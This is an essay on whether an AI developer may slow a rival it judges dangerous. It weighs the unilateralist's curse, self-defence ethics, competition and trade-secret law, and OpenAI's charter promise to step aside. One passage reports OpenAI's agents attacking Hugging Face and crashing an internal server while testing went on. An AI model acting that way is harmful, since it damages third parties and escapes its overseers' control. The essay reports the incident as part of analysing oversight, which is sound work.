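The errors are also not independent, because rival developers read the same incident reports and hear the same gossip about each other. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analyse a model in which agents' judgements have a common component. If the correlation is 0.5, at least one of five agents does the harmful act 41% of the time, compared with 58% if their errors were independent, because their mistakes tend to coincide. Correlation also makes voting less reliable. A majority of five is wrong 11% of the time instead of 3%, and even an unlimited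 number of voters would be wrong 8% of the time. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI companies, but Li and Hai found an average of about 0.6 among language models from different families.

Bias is probably a bigger problem than correlation. R's competitors gain if they conclude that R is dangerous and should go slower. Suppose this bias adds 1 to all five estimates. Each agent is then wrong half the time, the harmful act happens 97% of the time, and a majority vote is no better than tossing a coin. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out in a footnote to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* that such a bias is separate from the curse, since even a single biased agent is likely to go wrong.

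A supplier, by contrast, is biased in R's favour, because it loses a customer if it refuses to sell to R. If it refuses anyway, that is better evidence against R than anything S or T concludes, unless the supplier also has a stake in one of R's rivals.

### Whether R is the unilateralist

S could reply that R acted unilaterally first, by training ever more powerful models and so exposing everyone to a risk that most people might veto if they could. This resembles another example from Bostrom and colleagues, in which nineteen of twenty nations decide against cooling the planet with sulphate aerosols and the twentieth does it anyway.

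Some evidence suggests that the public would veto the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes an October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. But these objections apply to the whole field, including S, so they support a general slowdown much more than they support letting S overtake R.

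A vote among frontier AI developers on whether to continue would be skewed because it would leave out those most likely to vote no. Bostrom and colleagues mention agents who could have acquired the ability to do something but didn't because they thought it was a bad idea. Many people who consider frontier AI too dangerous to build have presumably stayed out of the business for that reason.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts the familiar case for racing against a careless rival into a formula and calls it the "saviour's trap". In this model, a developer that considers itself safer than its rival has an extra incentive to finish first, equal to the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between their chances of avoiding one. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 90% chance of building AI safely, its rival has an 80% chance, and the harm from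 a catastrophe would be 100 times what the winner stands to gain. The extra incentive is then ten times what the winner stands to gain. Those who fear a catastrophe most therefore have the most reason to race. Tan names Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who have justified their companies' pace by claiming to be the safer developer.

Tan presents this as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but it is better described as a related problem, because the race speeds up when each developer overrates itself, even without random error. If two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

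So R may well be a unilateralist, but S still has reason to worry about being one too. If any of five actors can decide alone that R is too reckless to continue, whichever actor has the worst opinion of R makes the decision.

### Objections to the curse

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society already handles most cases. A researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. Entrepreneurs mostly pursue ideas that others consider worthless, and the economy benefits from the few who turn out to be right. In Armstrong's view, the curse matters most for extreme but unlikely disasters, in areas with too little regulation, and for new technologies. He names future AI as an example of all three.

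Interference with an AI company falls partly outside those areas. Courts have long experience with poached employees and broken contracts, and they can correct some mistakes. But they examine whether S has wronged R or harmed competition, not whether slowing R made a catastrophe less likely, which is the judgement S is most likely to get wrong.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a different objection, based on history. It lists people who did great good by acting against the views of those around them, including Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a nuclear alarm to be false. The essay argues that conformity, loyalty and fear of punishment already hold people back, and that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the drawbacks.

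Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, saying it is "not at all clear" that the world would have been better off if everyone had followed their principle. In the 2013 version, they observe that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and they call such implications embarrassing. They suggest that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than failed ones. If unilateralism really has done more good than harm, it may have counteracted a strong habit of deference, in which case removing it while the habit remains could make things worse. Or humanity may have in effect placed one large bet on science that succeeded by luck, in which case the principle still holds. Luck is the more worrying explanation for AI, because humanity might not recover from a losing bet.

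The historical examples don't help S's case much, because Tubman and Petrov took personal risks and gained no market share. An employee of R who reveals that the company is hiding safety failures would be a closer parallel to them. The 2016 paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak, but the paper suggests that the result could change if outsiders had a vote. A comment on the historical essay adds that the model's assumption that everyone wants the common good fails here, because many of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the papers revealed. That assumption would also fail for R's executives.

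The 2013 paper also raises the concern that the principle could help powerful groups work together. In its example, society would prefer mafia bosses to decide for themselves whether to quit a cartel, because the cartel is then more likely to fall apart. If frontier developers always deferred to each other before acting, they might become less willing to expose one another's failures.

### Reading other people's silence

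The most technical objection is that sensible agents wouldn't behave as the model assumes. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* adapts a result about juries by the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Suppose that slowing R is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each of five actors has an impression that is right 75% of the time. S thinks it should act, and reasons as follows:

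1. S's choice makes a difference only if none of the other four acts.
2. If they follow their own impressions and none of them acts, all four must think that slowing R is a bad idea.
3. With one impression in favour and four equally reliable ones against, the chance that slowing R is good is only 1 in 28. S should hold back.
4. The others can reason in the same way and would hold back whatever they thought. Their silence then reveals nothing, and S should act after all.

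Actors can escape this loop if each one with a favourable impression acts only some of the time. With fifteen actors, the right frequency is about 15%. If the act is harmful, someone then takes it 43% of the time, compared with 99% when everyone follows their own impression, and adding more actors no longer makes a harmful act almost certain. But if the act is good, nobody takes it 18% of the time. Overall, the actors are wrong about 30% of the time, which is worse than the 25% for one actor deciding alone. A majority vote among the fifteen would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

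Companies may reason this way better than most people do. The article cites research by Hendricks and colleagues (2003), who found that firms bidding in US federal auctions were impressively good at avoiding the winner's curse. But bidders at an auction know roughly what everyone is trying to do. If T and the supplier haven't moved against R, they may think it would be a mistake, but they may also be worried about a lawsuit or be waiting for S to bear the cost, as Konrad's model of sabotage predicts. Their inaction is therefore weaker evidence than the 1-in-28 calculation assumes, and S would learn more by asking people who understand R's work but wouldn't benefit from R's decline.

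S can't avoid the curse entirely this way, so it still needs a margin for error. In the example, each of the five actors should require an estimate of R's risk slightly above 0.26 before acting, and S's original estimate of 0.3 meets that threshold. If rivalry has inflated the estimate by 0.04, the corrected figure of 0.26 falls just short. With a more realistic standard deviation of 0.1, and a true risk that could vary as widely, the threshold rises above 0.32, and 0.3 is too low even if S is unbiased. Overlapping evidence would lower the threshold somewhat, because five actors who think alike have fewer separate chances to go wrong, but it would also give them less reason to trust each other's agreement.

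## Whether a dangerous developer is a fair target, and for whom

Suppose S has allowed for its own bias and error, and slowing R would make a catastrophe less likely. S may still have no right to do it. A bystander may take the car keys from a drunk who is about to drive home, but not from a sober neighbour with a bad driving record, even if the roads would be safer without him. S needs to know whether R is more like the drunk or the neighbour, and whether a rival is the right one to intervene.

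Much of what S could do needs no special justification. R doesn't own its customers or its staff, so S doesn't wrong R by offering them something better. S does need a justification for acts that would ordinarily wrong R, such as lying about it, persuading a supplier to break a contract or damaging its computers. The most promising one comes from the ethics of self-defence, and it has six premises:

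1. R imposes a grave risk on people who haven't agreed to it.
2. Those responsible for such a risk are liable to defensive harm, meaning that they have lost their right against the harm needed to stop them.
3. The harm is proportionate to the danger it averts.
4. No gentler means would do.
5. The interference is likely to work.
6. S is entitled to act.

R needs to defeat only one of them.

### Risk without consent

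In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right is overridden if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Driving probably meets these conditions, because drivers endanger one another but nearly all of them gain from using the roads.

R probably fails Hansson's test, though it could argue that AI passes too. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which would benefit nearly everyone. But the test applies to each person separately, so a large total benefit isn't enough. Someone with a disease that AI might cure could reasonably accept the danger, while a healthy child has less to gain and more to lose. The system also has to be fair, and R's owners would collect much of the profit while everyone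 bears the danger. S probably fails the test as well. In the example, it accounts for only 0.02 of the overall risk of 0.26, compared with R's 0.15, but it hasn't asked anyone's permission either.

R may also dispute the size of the risk. S puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.3, but R might sincerely put it at 0.01. On a common view of self-defence, liability depends on the facts and not on what the defender believes. Someone who mistakes an actor's stage gun for a real one and shoots him may have an excuse, but the actor did nothing to lose his right not to be shot. On this view, S likewise wrongs R by sabotaging it if R's models are in fact safe, however strong the evidence of danger looked.

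### Who is liable

Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Self-Defense* (1991), imagines a truck bearing down on someone who can't escape but has an anti-tank gun. She argues that the victim may fire even if the driver is blameless because someone else drugged him, since the driver would otherwise violate the victim's right to life. By this reasoning, R's good intentions wouldn't rule it out as a fair target. But the truck will certainly hit its victim unless someone stops it, whereas R has only a 0.15 chance of causing a catastrophe. There is a 0.85 chance that S would be harming a company that wouldn't have caused one.

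Jeff McMahan's account suits risky activities better. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), he argues that people become liable by being morally responsible for an unjust threat. One of his examples is a careful driver whose well-maintained car veers towards a pedestrian in a freak accident. She isn't at fault, but she chose to drive knowing that cars occasionally kill people, and the pedestrian made no such choice. McMahan concludes that the pedestrian may harm her in self-defence.

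R chose to build a technology that much of its industry considers dangerous, so on this account it is liable if the threat is real. But S is like the careful driver, who is still liable despite taking precautions. McMahan would have the harm fall on whoever is more responsible, which favours S in a dispute with R but gives the public a claim against both.

The argument also applies to developers other than R. Once S has cut R's chance of being first to 0.2 and the others' chances have risen in proportion, R accounts for 0.06 of the overall risk, T for 0.064 and U for 0.08. If S slowed R for being the most dangerous developer, it would then have the same reason to slow U, and perhaps T after that.

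A company's losses also fall on people, and responsibility within a company is hard to trace. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, describes the weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by the agents to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. It isn't publicly known whether the board committee that oversees safety had heard about the earlier failures. The company as a whole had plenty of warning, but the responders, their managers and the directors each held only part of the responsibility.

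Most of the people whom an attack on R would harm had less to do with the danger than any of these. A pension fund that holds R's shares and a customer with a monthly subscription both help to finance R, but on McMahan's account such small contributions make them liable to small harms at most, which may include losing some money.

### Acting before the danger is imminent

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) separates pre-emptive war, which forestalls an imminent attack, from preventive war, which aims to stop a rival from becoming too strong. Walzer accepts a first strike if the other side has shown an intent to injure, is actively preparing to do so, and waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thinks Israel met this standard when it struck Egypt in 1967. Wars to preserve the balance of power, such as the War of the Spanish Succession, don't meet it. Allowing states to attack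 anyone who might one day threaten them would lead to endless wars.

By Walzer's standard, slowing R looks preventive. R doesn't intend to injure anyone, and its preparations consist of training its next model, which S is doing too. S might reply that AI gives no warning comparable to an army gathering at the border, so if a system escapes, the last chance to stop R may have passed unnoticed.

This is a serious reply, because imminence often stands in for necessity. A captive whose kidnapper plans to kill him next week needn't wait if tonight is his only chance to escape. But he may act early only because he has no other chance, so S would likewise have to show that nobody could restrain R later or by gentler means.

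This is difficult to show for a real company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security, and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. Not For Private Gain doubts that a committee of part-time directors, apparently without dedicated staff, can supervise the company properly. Even so, someone who thought OpenAI reckless could take the evidence to the committee or the attorneys general before harming anybody.

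### Proportion depends on success

Whether the interference is proportionate depends much less on how badly S hurts R than on who replaces R. Almost any loss to R's shareholders can seem proportionate if the act might prevent a catastrophe, but the act might also make one more likely. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people. If the other developers gain in proportion when S slows R, the overall risk falls by 0.024, which saves 24,000 lives on average. If U takes R's place, the risk rises by 0.06, which causes 60,000 more deaths on average. If these are the only two possibilities, S has to be more than 71% sure of the first before acting does more good than harm.

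Slowing R can also harm its users. *Killing in War* (McMahan, 2009) distinguishes harm to people who are liable from harm to bystanders, which is harder to justify. A hospital that uses R's models to manage its records is a bystander, since it hasn't threatened anyone. Hiring R's researchers, which delays the next model, is therefore easier to defend than disabling R's servers, which cuts off the hospital immediately.

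### Hypocrisy and profit

Thomson thinks that a passer-by, like the person in the truck's path, may stop the truck, so S doesn't have to be R's victim to act. The problem for S is that it builds the same technology as R.

In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), G. A. Cohen examines how critics lose the standing to condemn a wrongdoer. They may have done the same thing themselves, or they may share responsibility for the wrong. R can raise both objections against S. S also trains frontier models, and if S's racing pushed R to cut corners, S helped create the danger. Neither objection shows that R is safe, since an accusation can be true even if the critic lacks the standing to make it.

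Someone who lacks the standing to condemn an act may still be permitted to prevent it. A drunk who takes another drunk's keys is in no position to lecture him, but he has still prevented an accident. Hypocrisy is therefore a weaker objection to interference than it first seems. It matters most when S's method depends on blame, as a publicity campaign does.

Patrick Todd argues in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019) that hypocrites and accomplices both lose their standing to blame because they aren't committed to the values they appeal to. On this view, S can make mistakes and keep its standing if it treats its own failures as it wants R to treat R's. In his September essay, Amodei asked every frontier company, including his own, to act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it. A company that says this and then changes how it works has better standing to criticise OpenAI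 than one that treats the incident only as a rival's failure.

S also profits from R's delay. That alone doesn't make the interference wrong, since lifeguards are also paid to protect people. But S, unlike a lifeguard, earns more when it finds a danger to act on. Thomas Edison was in a similar position when he campaigned against alternating current as deadly while selling direct current. The unilateralist's curse already made S's judgement unreliable, and its financial interest gives others a further reason to discount it.

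### Enforcing a rule that no authority has made

John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that where there is no government, anyone may enforce the moral law against those who break it. He also thought that people are bad judges in their own cause, and that this is a main reason for having governments. R and S have a government, but it hasn't forbidden what R is doing. S would therefore be writing the rule as well as enforcing it, which goes further than a vigilante who enforces an existing law.

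Some laws do cover frontier AI, however. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois. He describes the policy behind them as requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. If R breaks such a law, S can report the violation. The case is harder if R is reckless but obeys every law.

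Even people at leading developers would give the state the power to stop R. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks a basic function of the state is to solve coordination problems that private actors won't. He would outlaw dangerous development unless a neutral third party had certified that the developer met clear safety standards. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He adds that the law must guard against political favouritism.

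Karpf gives a reason for keeping this power away from the industry. He argues that outside evaluators with desks at Anthropic would depend on the company for their salaries or hope for a job there, and would end up like the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who failed to expose the fraud at Enron. Bank supervisors do better because the government places them in the banks. Karpf is worried about companies that go easy on themselves, but a company policing a rival would be biased toward harshness, so his argument for a public authority applies in that case too.

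Private parties sometimes uphold a standard before any law requires it, as biologists did when they paused recombinant DNA research in 1974. But those biologists were restraining themselves, while S would be restraining someone else. Withholding one's own cooperation, as when a supplier refuses to sell to R, falls between the two. It requires less authority than force or deception because R usually has no right to that cooperation.

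A campaign group builds no models and gains no market share, so R can't easily accuse it of hypocrisy. But the group may know little about R's safeguards, and it may have a reason to exaggerate, since alarming stories may bring in more donations than measured ones. An employee of R knows much more. She shares responsibility for what R does, which gives her a stronger duty to stop contributing, though on Cohen's account it also weakens her standing to condemn R. She can refuse dangerous work on her own authority, but if she wants to warn the public, she has to weigh the danger against her promise of confidentiality.

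A state has the best claim to target a dangerous developer, because it can make one rule for every developer, hear R's defence, and answer to courts and voters. It loses that advantage if it picks a target for reasons other than the danger the developer poses. In early 2026 the US government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused it unrestricted military use of its AI (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). Whatever its merits, that decision was not based on how carefully Anthropic worked to prevent a catastrophe.

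### What competitors may do to each other

Businesses harm each other every day, and usually nobody objects. Joseph Heath explains in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) that society allows competition because it gives people better and cheaper goods. Rivals may therefore harm and even bankrupt each other by means that serve this purpose, but not by means that defeat it, such as deceiving customers, keeping newcomers out of the market or leaving third parties to bear the damage.

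By this standard, S may build a better model and take all of R's customers. It may hire R's chip engineer if it has work for her, but not just to leave her idle. It may publish an honest comparison of the two companies' safety tests, because customers choose better when they know what they are buying, but it may not spread rumours.

S could object that the market for frontier AI is already failing. R's customers pay for its models, but nobody compensates strangers for the danger R exposes them to, so R can profit from carelessness. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. S might argue that if the market doesn't serve its purpose, there is no reason to follow rules justified only by that purpose.

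On Heath's approach, companies shouldn't exploit market failures or oppose regulation that would correct them. So R ought to reduce its risk, and S ought to support a law that makes R do so. It doesn't follow that S may use unfair means to make R reduce its risk. S also benefits from the same market failure, since nobody charges it for its own 0.02 of the risk.

### Honesty when the stakes are extreme

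*Integrity for consequentialists* (Christiano, 2016) gives people who care only about preventing a catastrophe a reason to keep to ordinary honesty. Such people may find these limits too fussy if a lie about R would save thousands of lives. Paul Christiano is an AI safety researcher who has since become tied to one possible target: according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, OpenAI's nonprofit parent appointed him to its board in September 2026.

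His rule is to judge each option as if choosing it would make everyone know that one is the kind of person who chooses it. Suppose S is considering spreading a false rumour about R's security. S has to consider what would have happened if everyone had known all along that it lies about rivals it considers dangerous. T wouldn't have shared its test results with S, and regulators wouldn't have believed S's true warnings about R.

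Secrecy helps less than S might expect. Christiano argues that people may react about ten times as strongly to discovering misconduct that had a 5% chance of discovery as to discovering misconduct that had a 50% chance. They have seen fewer cases of well-hidden misconduct, so they learn more from each one, and they consider cheating that was unlikely to be noticed better evidence of someone's character. If he is right, the expected loss of trust is the same in both cases, because 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 × 10.

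The rule mainly excludes interference that S would be ashamed to announce. It doesn't forbid all lies or all attacks on R. Christiano says he would sometimes lie to protect information, and he treats breaking a promise as a harm to be weighed rather than as unthinkable. S could announce that it won't sell model access to any developer that fails a particular safety test, since it would be happy for everyone to know this.

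*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* questions whether this is enough. People find it easier to trust someone who hates lying than someone who only wants to avoid a reputation for lying. If so, other developers would trust S more if it refused to deceive them regardless of what its calculations showed.

One objection is that honesty can't matter more than human survival. Walzer himself allows a community to break the rules of war in what he calls a supreme emergency, when the danger is both catastrophic and imminent. He thinks Britain may have faced one when it stood alone against Nazi Germany and began bombing German cities, but he doesn't extend the excuse to the later years of the war, when most of the bombing took place.

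S would struggle to show that the danger from R is imminent in this sense. Extreme stakes also make a mistake more harmful. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people rather than a million, interference does a thousand times as much good if it succeeds and a thousand times as much harm if it is misjudged. High stakes do outweigh R's lost profits, which stay the same size, but they don't make S any more likely to be right.

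Trust may also become more valuable as the stakes rise. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could race to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. Each country may then prefer to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, which is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma.

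Suppose S and R take the place of the countries, and a dishonest attack on R guarantees that S finishes first but ends any chance of both holding back. If R was going to race regardless, the attack lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. If R would have held back with S, the attack raises the risk from 10% to 50%. With these numbers, the attack is a mistake if the chance that R would have held back was more than one in five.

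S could avoid this conclusion if it knew that R would never cooperate. But R may be just as sure that S would never cooperate. A sincere actor who fears concentrated power more than carelessness could also cite extreme stakes to justify deceiving the public about S.

### Tests of sincerity

Outsiders can't see S's motives, but they can ask what S would accept. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, US courts asked similar questions of doctors who had boycotted chiropractors.

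One check on S's fairness is whether it would accept the treatment it wants for R. If S wants chip suppliers to cut off R for failing a safety test, it should agree in advance that they may cut off S for failing the same test. Anthropic's support for binding rules is some evidence that it would accept such treatment, since a government with the powers Amodei proposes could block Anthropic's own models. Karpf gives this support little weight because he expects Anthropic to revise its proposals if they ever get in its way. S's agreement is most informative when S has a real chance of failing the standard it proposes.

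It also matters whether S would give up the commercial gain. S could donate what it earns from R's former customers, or delay a share sale that would profit from R's troubles. Karpf points out that Amodei's concern about AI hasn't led him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

In this example, slowing R reduces the overall risk only because careful S takes some of R's place. Suppose S slows itself too, so that its chance of being first stays at 0.2 and R's lost 0.3 goes to T and U in proportion. T's chance rises to 0.4 and U's to 0.2. The overall risk is then 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.26, the same as before anyone acted. A sincere S should therefore give away the money but keep its improved chance of being first. An ambitious S would want to keep that chance too, so keeping it doesn't show that S is sincere.

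Finally, S should be willing to stop once R meets a stated standard. S should publish the standard before it begins and let someone else decide when R has met it. If the others gain in proportion, slowing R reduces the danger only while R's chance of causing a catastrophe is above 0.22. If R improved to 0.2 and S carried on, S would make a catastrophe more likely. If S raised the standard whenever R came close to meeting it, R could fairly conclude that S had never been acting for safety.

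### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a promise more demanding than any of these tests. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

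If R made such a promise and kept it, a safer developer that was ahead would have no need to slow R down. R would have consented, so its liability to defensive harm wouldn't matter. But OpenAI didn't say who would decide whether a competitor was close enough and careful enough. If OpenAI decides, it has an obvious interest in finding that the competitor is not.

The promise formally remains in place. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California made the charter part of their terms for not objecting, though they worded the obligation differently. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment that the new for-profit company will use the charter's principles to carry out its mission. In the California agreement, the company promises to publish the charter, which the agreement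 describes as setting out those principles.

In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain reads these terms as renewing OpenAI's commitment to step aside, which the company's original restructuring proposal had not mentioned. The group adds that the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation and would legally bind the company only if it were.

Six months later, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, left out the promise but didn't withdraw it. He wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI could do that without giving up the race. Desmarais reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but this goes beyond what Altman wrote, and OpenAI's website still carried the full charter in June 2026. However, Altman also committed to being open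 about when, how and why the company's principles change, and he didn't explain the omission.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the promise and to describe how it has prepared to keep it. The coalition wants the answer in the company's first annual report on its mission, which the California agreement requires. To answer convincingly, OpenAI would need to name someone outside the company with the power to decide that a rival qualifies.

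## Hiring away a rival's staff

S can slow R without R's cooperation by offering its engineers better jobs. How much this reduces the danger depends on whether S puts them to work. Suppose that losing its best chip engineer would cut R's chance of being first from 0.5 to 0.45. If S puts her to work and gains everything R loses, then by the formula for who gains, the overall risk falls by 0.05 × (0.3 − 0.1), or 0.01. If S hires her only to deprive R, without giving her any work, the other developers gain in proportion and the risk falls by only 0.004.

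S could also persuade her to leave the field. That has the same effect as paying her to sit idle, and saves S her salary. But if she gets bored and joins U, the risk ends up 0.01 higher than it was at the start. The formula leaves out one advantage of her quitting: the whole field moves slightly slower than it would if she were speeding up S.

### The freedom to change jobs

The law mostly protects hiring a rival's staff to put them to work, because workers benefit from being free to move and the public benefits when they go where they are most productive. California, where most American frontier developers are based, goes further than most states. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids nearly all non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to work for a competitor after they leave. The law firm Proskauer's *Asset Marketing Systems, Inc. v. Gagnon* (2008) summarises a case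 in which a company dropped a software contractor and hired seven of his twelve employees to do the same work. The seven had signed non-compete clauses, but the court refused to enforce them.

English courts enforce noncompete clauses if they are no wider than the employer reasonably needs. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, has reportedly kept some departing researchers on full pay for up to a year while barring them from joining a competitor. DeepMind loses these researchers' work immediately, but their new employer doesn't benefit from it until the restriction ends.

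Even in California, S has to check what kind of contract R's engineer has. Most American employees work "at will", meaning either side can end the job at any time, and Littler's *California and Ninth Circuit Competitors Beware* explains that competitors are generally free to pursue them. If the engineer has agreed to stay for a fixed term, R could more easily sue S for inducing her to break the contract, a form of tortious interference.

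### Predatory hiring

Antitrust law also limits hiring by dominant companies. The leading decision is *Universal Analytics, Inc. v. MacNeal-Schwendler Corporation* (1990), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered what it believed was the first reported claim of predatory hiring under section 2 of the Sherman Act. Both companies sold versions of NASTRAN, an engineering program that NASA originally developed. MacNeal-Schwendler had about 90% of the market and Universal Analytics about 5%. In 1986 and 1987, MacNeal-Schwendler hired five of Universal Analytics' six key technical employees, whose specialty took two years of training.

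The court held that hiring is predatory when a company acquires talent to deny it to a competitor rather than to use it. A plaintiff can prove this by showing that the company intended to harm competition without helping itself, or that it clearly did not use the new employees. In a footnote, the court added that Universal Analytics might also have won by showing that its rival intended to pay the programmers more than it could reasonably expect to earn from their work.

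MacNeal-Schwendler won without a trial, despite seemingly strong evidence that it meant to harm Universal Analytics (UAI). A MacNeal-Schwendler executive had recommended the third hire in a memo that he told the chief executive to throw out, and one of his reasons was that "we wound UAI again". The court decided that this showed a secondary motive at most. The programmers had approached MacNeal-Schwendler themselves, their pay had risen by no more than 20%, they had started work in their specialties immediately, and they were free to go back.

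A safety motive would make S's position worse than MacNeal-Schwendler's. A company accused of predatory hiring defends itself by showing that it wanted the employee's work. If S's executives wrote that they were hiring the engineer to protect the world from R, they would give R evidence of the intent it has to prove. They might also offer her more than her work was worth to S, because they would also be paying to delay R. The court asked whether a company was trying to exclude rivals "on some basis other than efficiency", and R's recklessness is such a basis. The Supreme Court has refused to let engineers justify a restraint on competition by pointing to public safety, so S could hardly count on a court accepting that justification from it.

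S is nowhere near a monopoly, which protects it from a claim under section 2. The rule would matter far more to a developer that dominated the market and thought its closest rival reckless.

### Trade secrets

S may hire the engineer for her skills, but it may not acquire R's confidential files through her. The best-known dispute of this kind is *Waymo v. Uber*. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project, later called Waymo, shortly before he left in January 2016. He founded a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought that August. Waymo sued in 2017, and the judge ordered Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski away from work on lidar, the laser sensors at issue. Uber denied using Waymo's secrets but settled during the trial in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and was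 sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served the sentence.

xAI (now SpaceXAI) had much less success against OpenAI. It sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he took secrets about its Grok models to bring to OpenAI, and sued OpenAI itself the next month. Konduparty (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that Li never worked there and that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged them to steal, or that they used stolen secrets once they arrived, as North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026)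 reported.

xAI tried again, and in June Lin dismissed the amended complaint without letting the company revise it further. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains that she regarded questions about a candidate's past projects as a routine part of hiring. If such questions counted as inducing theft, any employer that asked them could face a lawsuit. xAI has appealed. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives bad actors "a roadmap" for avoiding liability.

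Plaintiffs do better when they can point to particular documents. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, accusing them of stealing secrets about consumer devices. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters in *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of Apple's staff is legal in California, but that taking and using its documents would be illegal. By October the judge was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, and OpenAI offered not to use the disputed information while the case continued, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). The trial is due in July 2027.

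A company can also use a lawsuit over a departing employee to slow the company that hired her. OpenAI countersued Apple in November. *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (Inquisitr, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that Apple has built a "trap" to use whenever it sees a chance to slow a potential competitor. OpenAI says that Apple encourages staff to work on personal devices and accounts, then accuses them of theft when they leave. Apple calls the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own case. Whoever is right, S should expect R to look for a similar claim, and should tell recruits to bring no files, including evidence of R's safety failures. Federal law protects an employee who confidentially gives a trade secret to a government official to report a suspected crime, but not one who gives it to a competitor.

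### What raids did to their targets

The clearest evidence that hiring away staff can slow an organisation comes from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre, which employed about 140 people before Uber hired 40 of them in 2015. Fontaine's *CMU robotics center rebuilding staff after 'Uber crisis'* reports that a year later the centre had hired ten replacements and was back up to about 100 staff. It puts the centre's expected research contracts for the year at $17 million to $18 million, down from $25 million to $27 million before the raid. Fortune's *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016) reports a steeper fall, from an average of $27 million to a projected $14 million, with $17 million expected the year after.

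The centre lost over a quarter of its staff and between a third and a half of its income. Yet it didn't abandon any research, and it had just won four federal projects worth more than $11 million over three years. The university also expanded its robotics master's programmes by a third, partly because Uber's hiring had created a shortage of roboticists.

Hiring away the staff had no obvious safety benefit. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture. Uber sold its self-driving division two years later. Waymo, which had also lost engineers to Uber, went on to run driverless taxis in several American cities.

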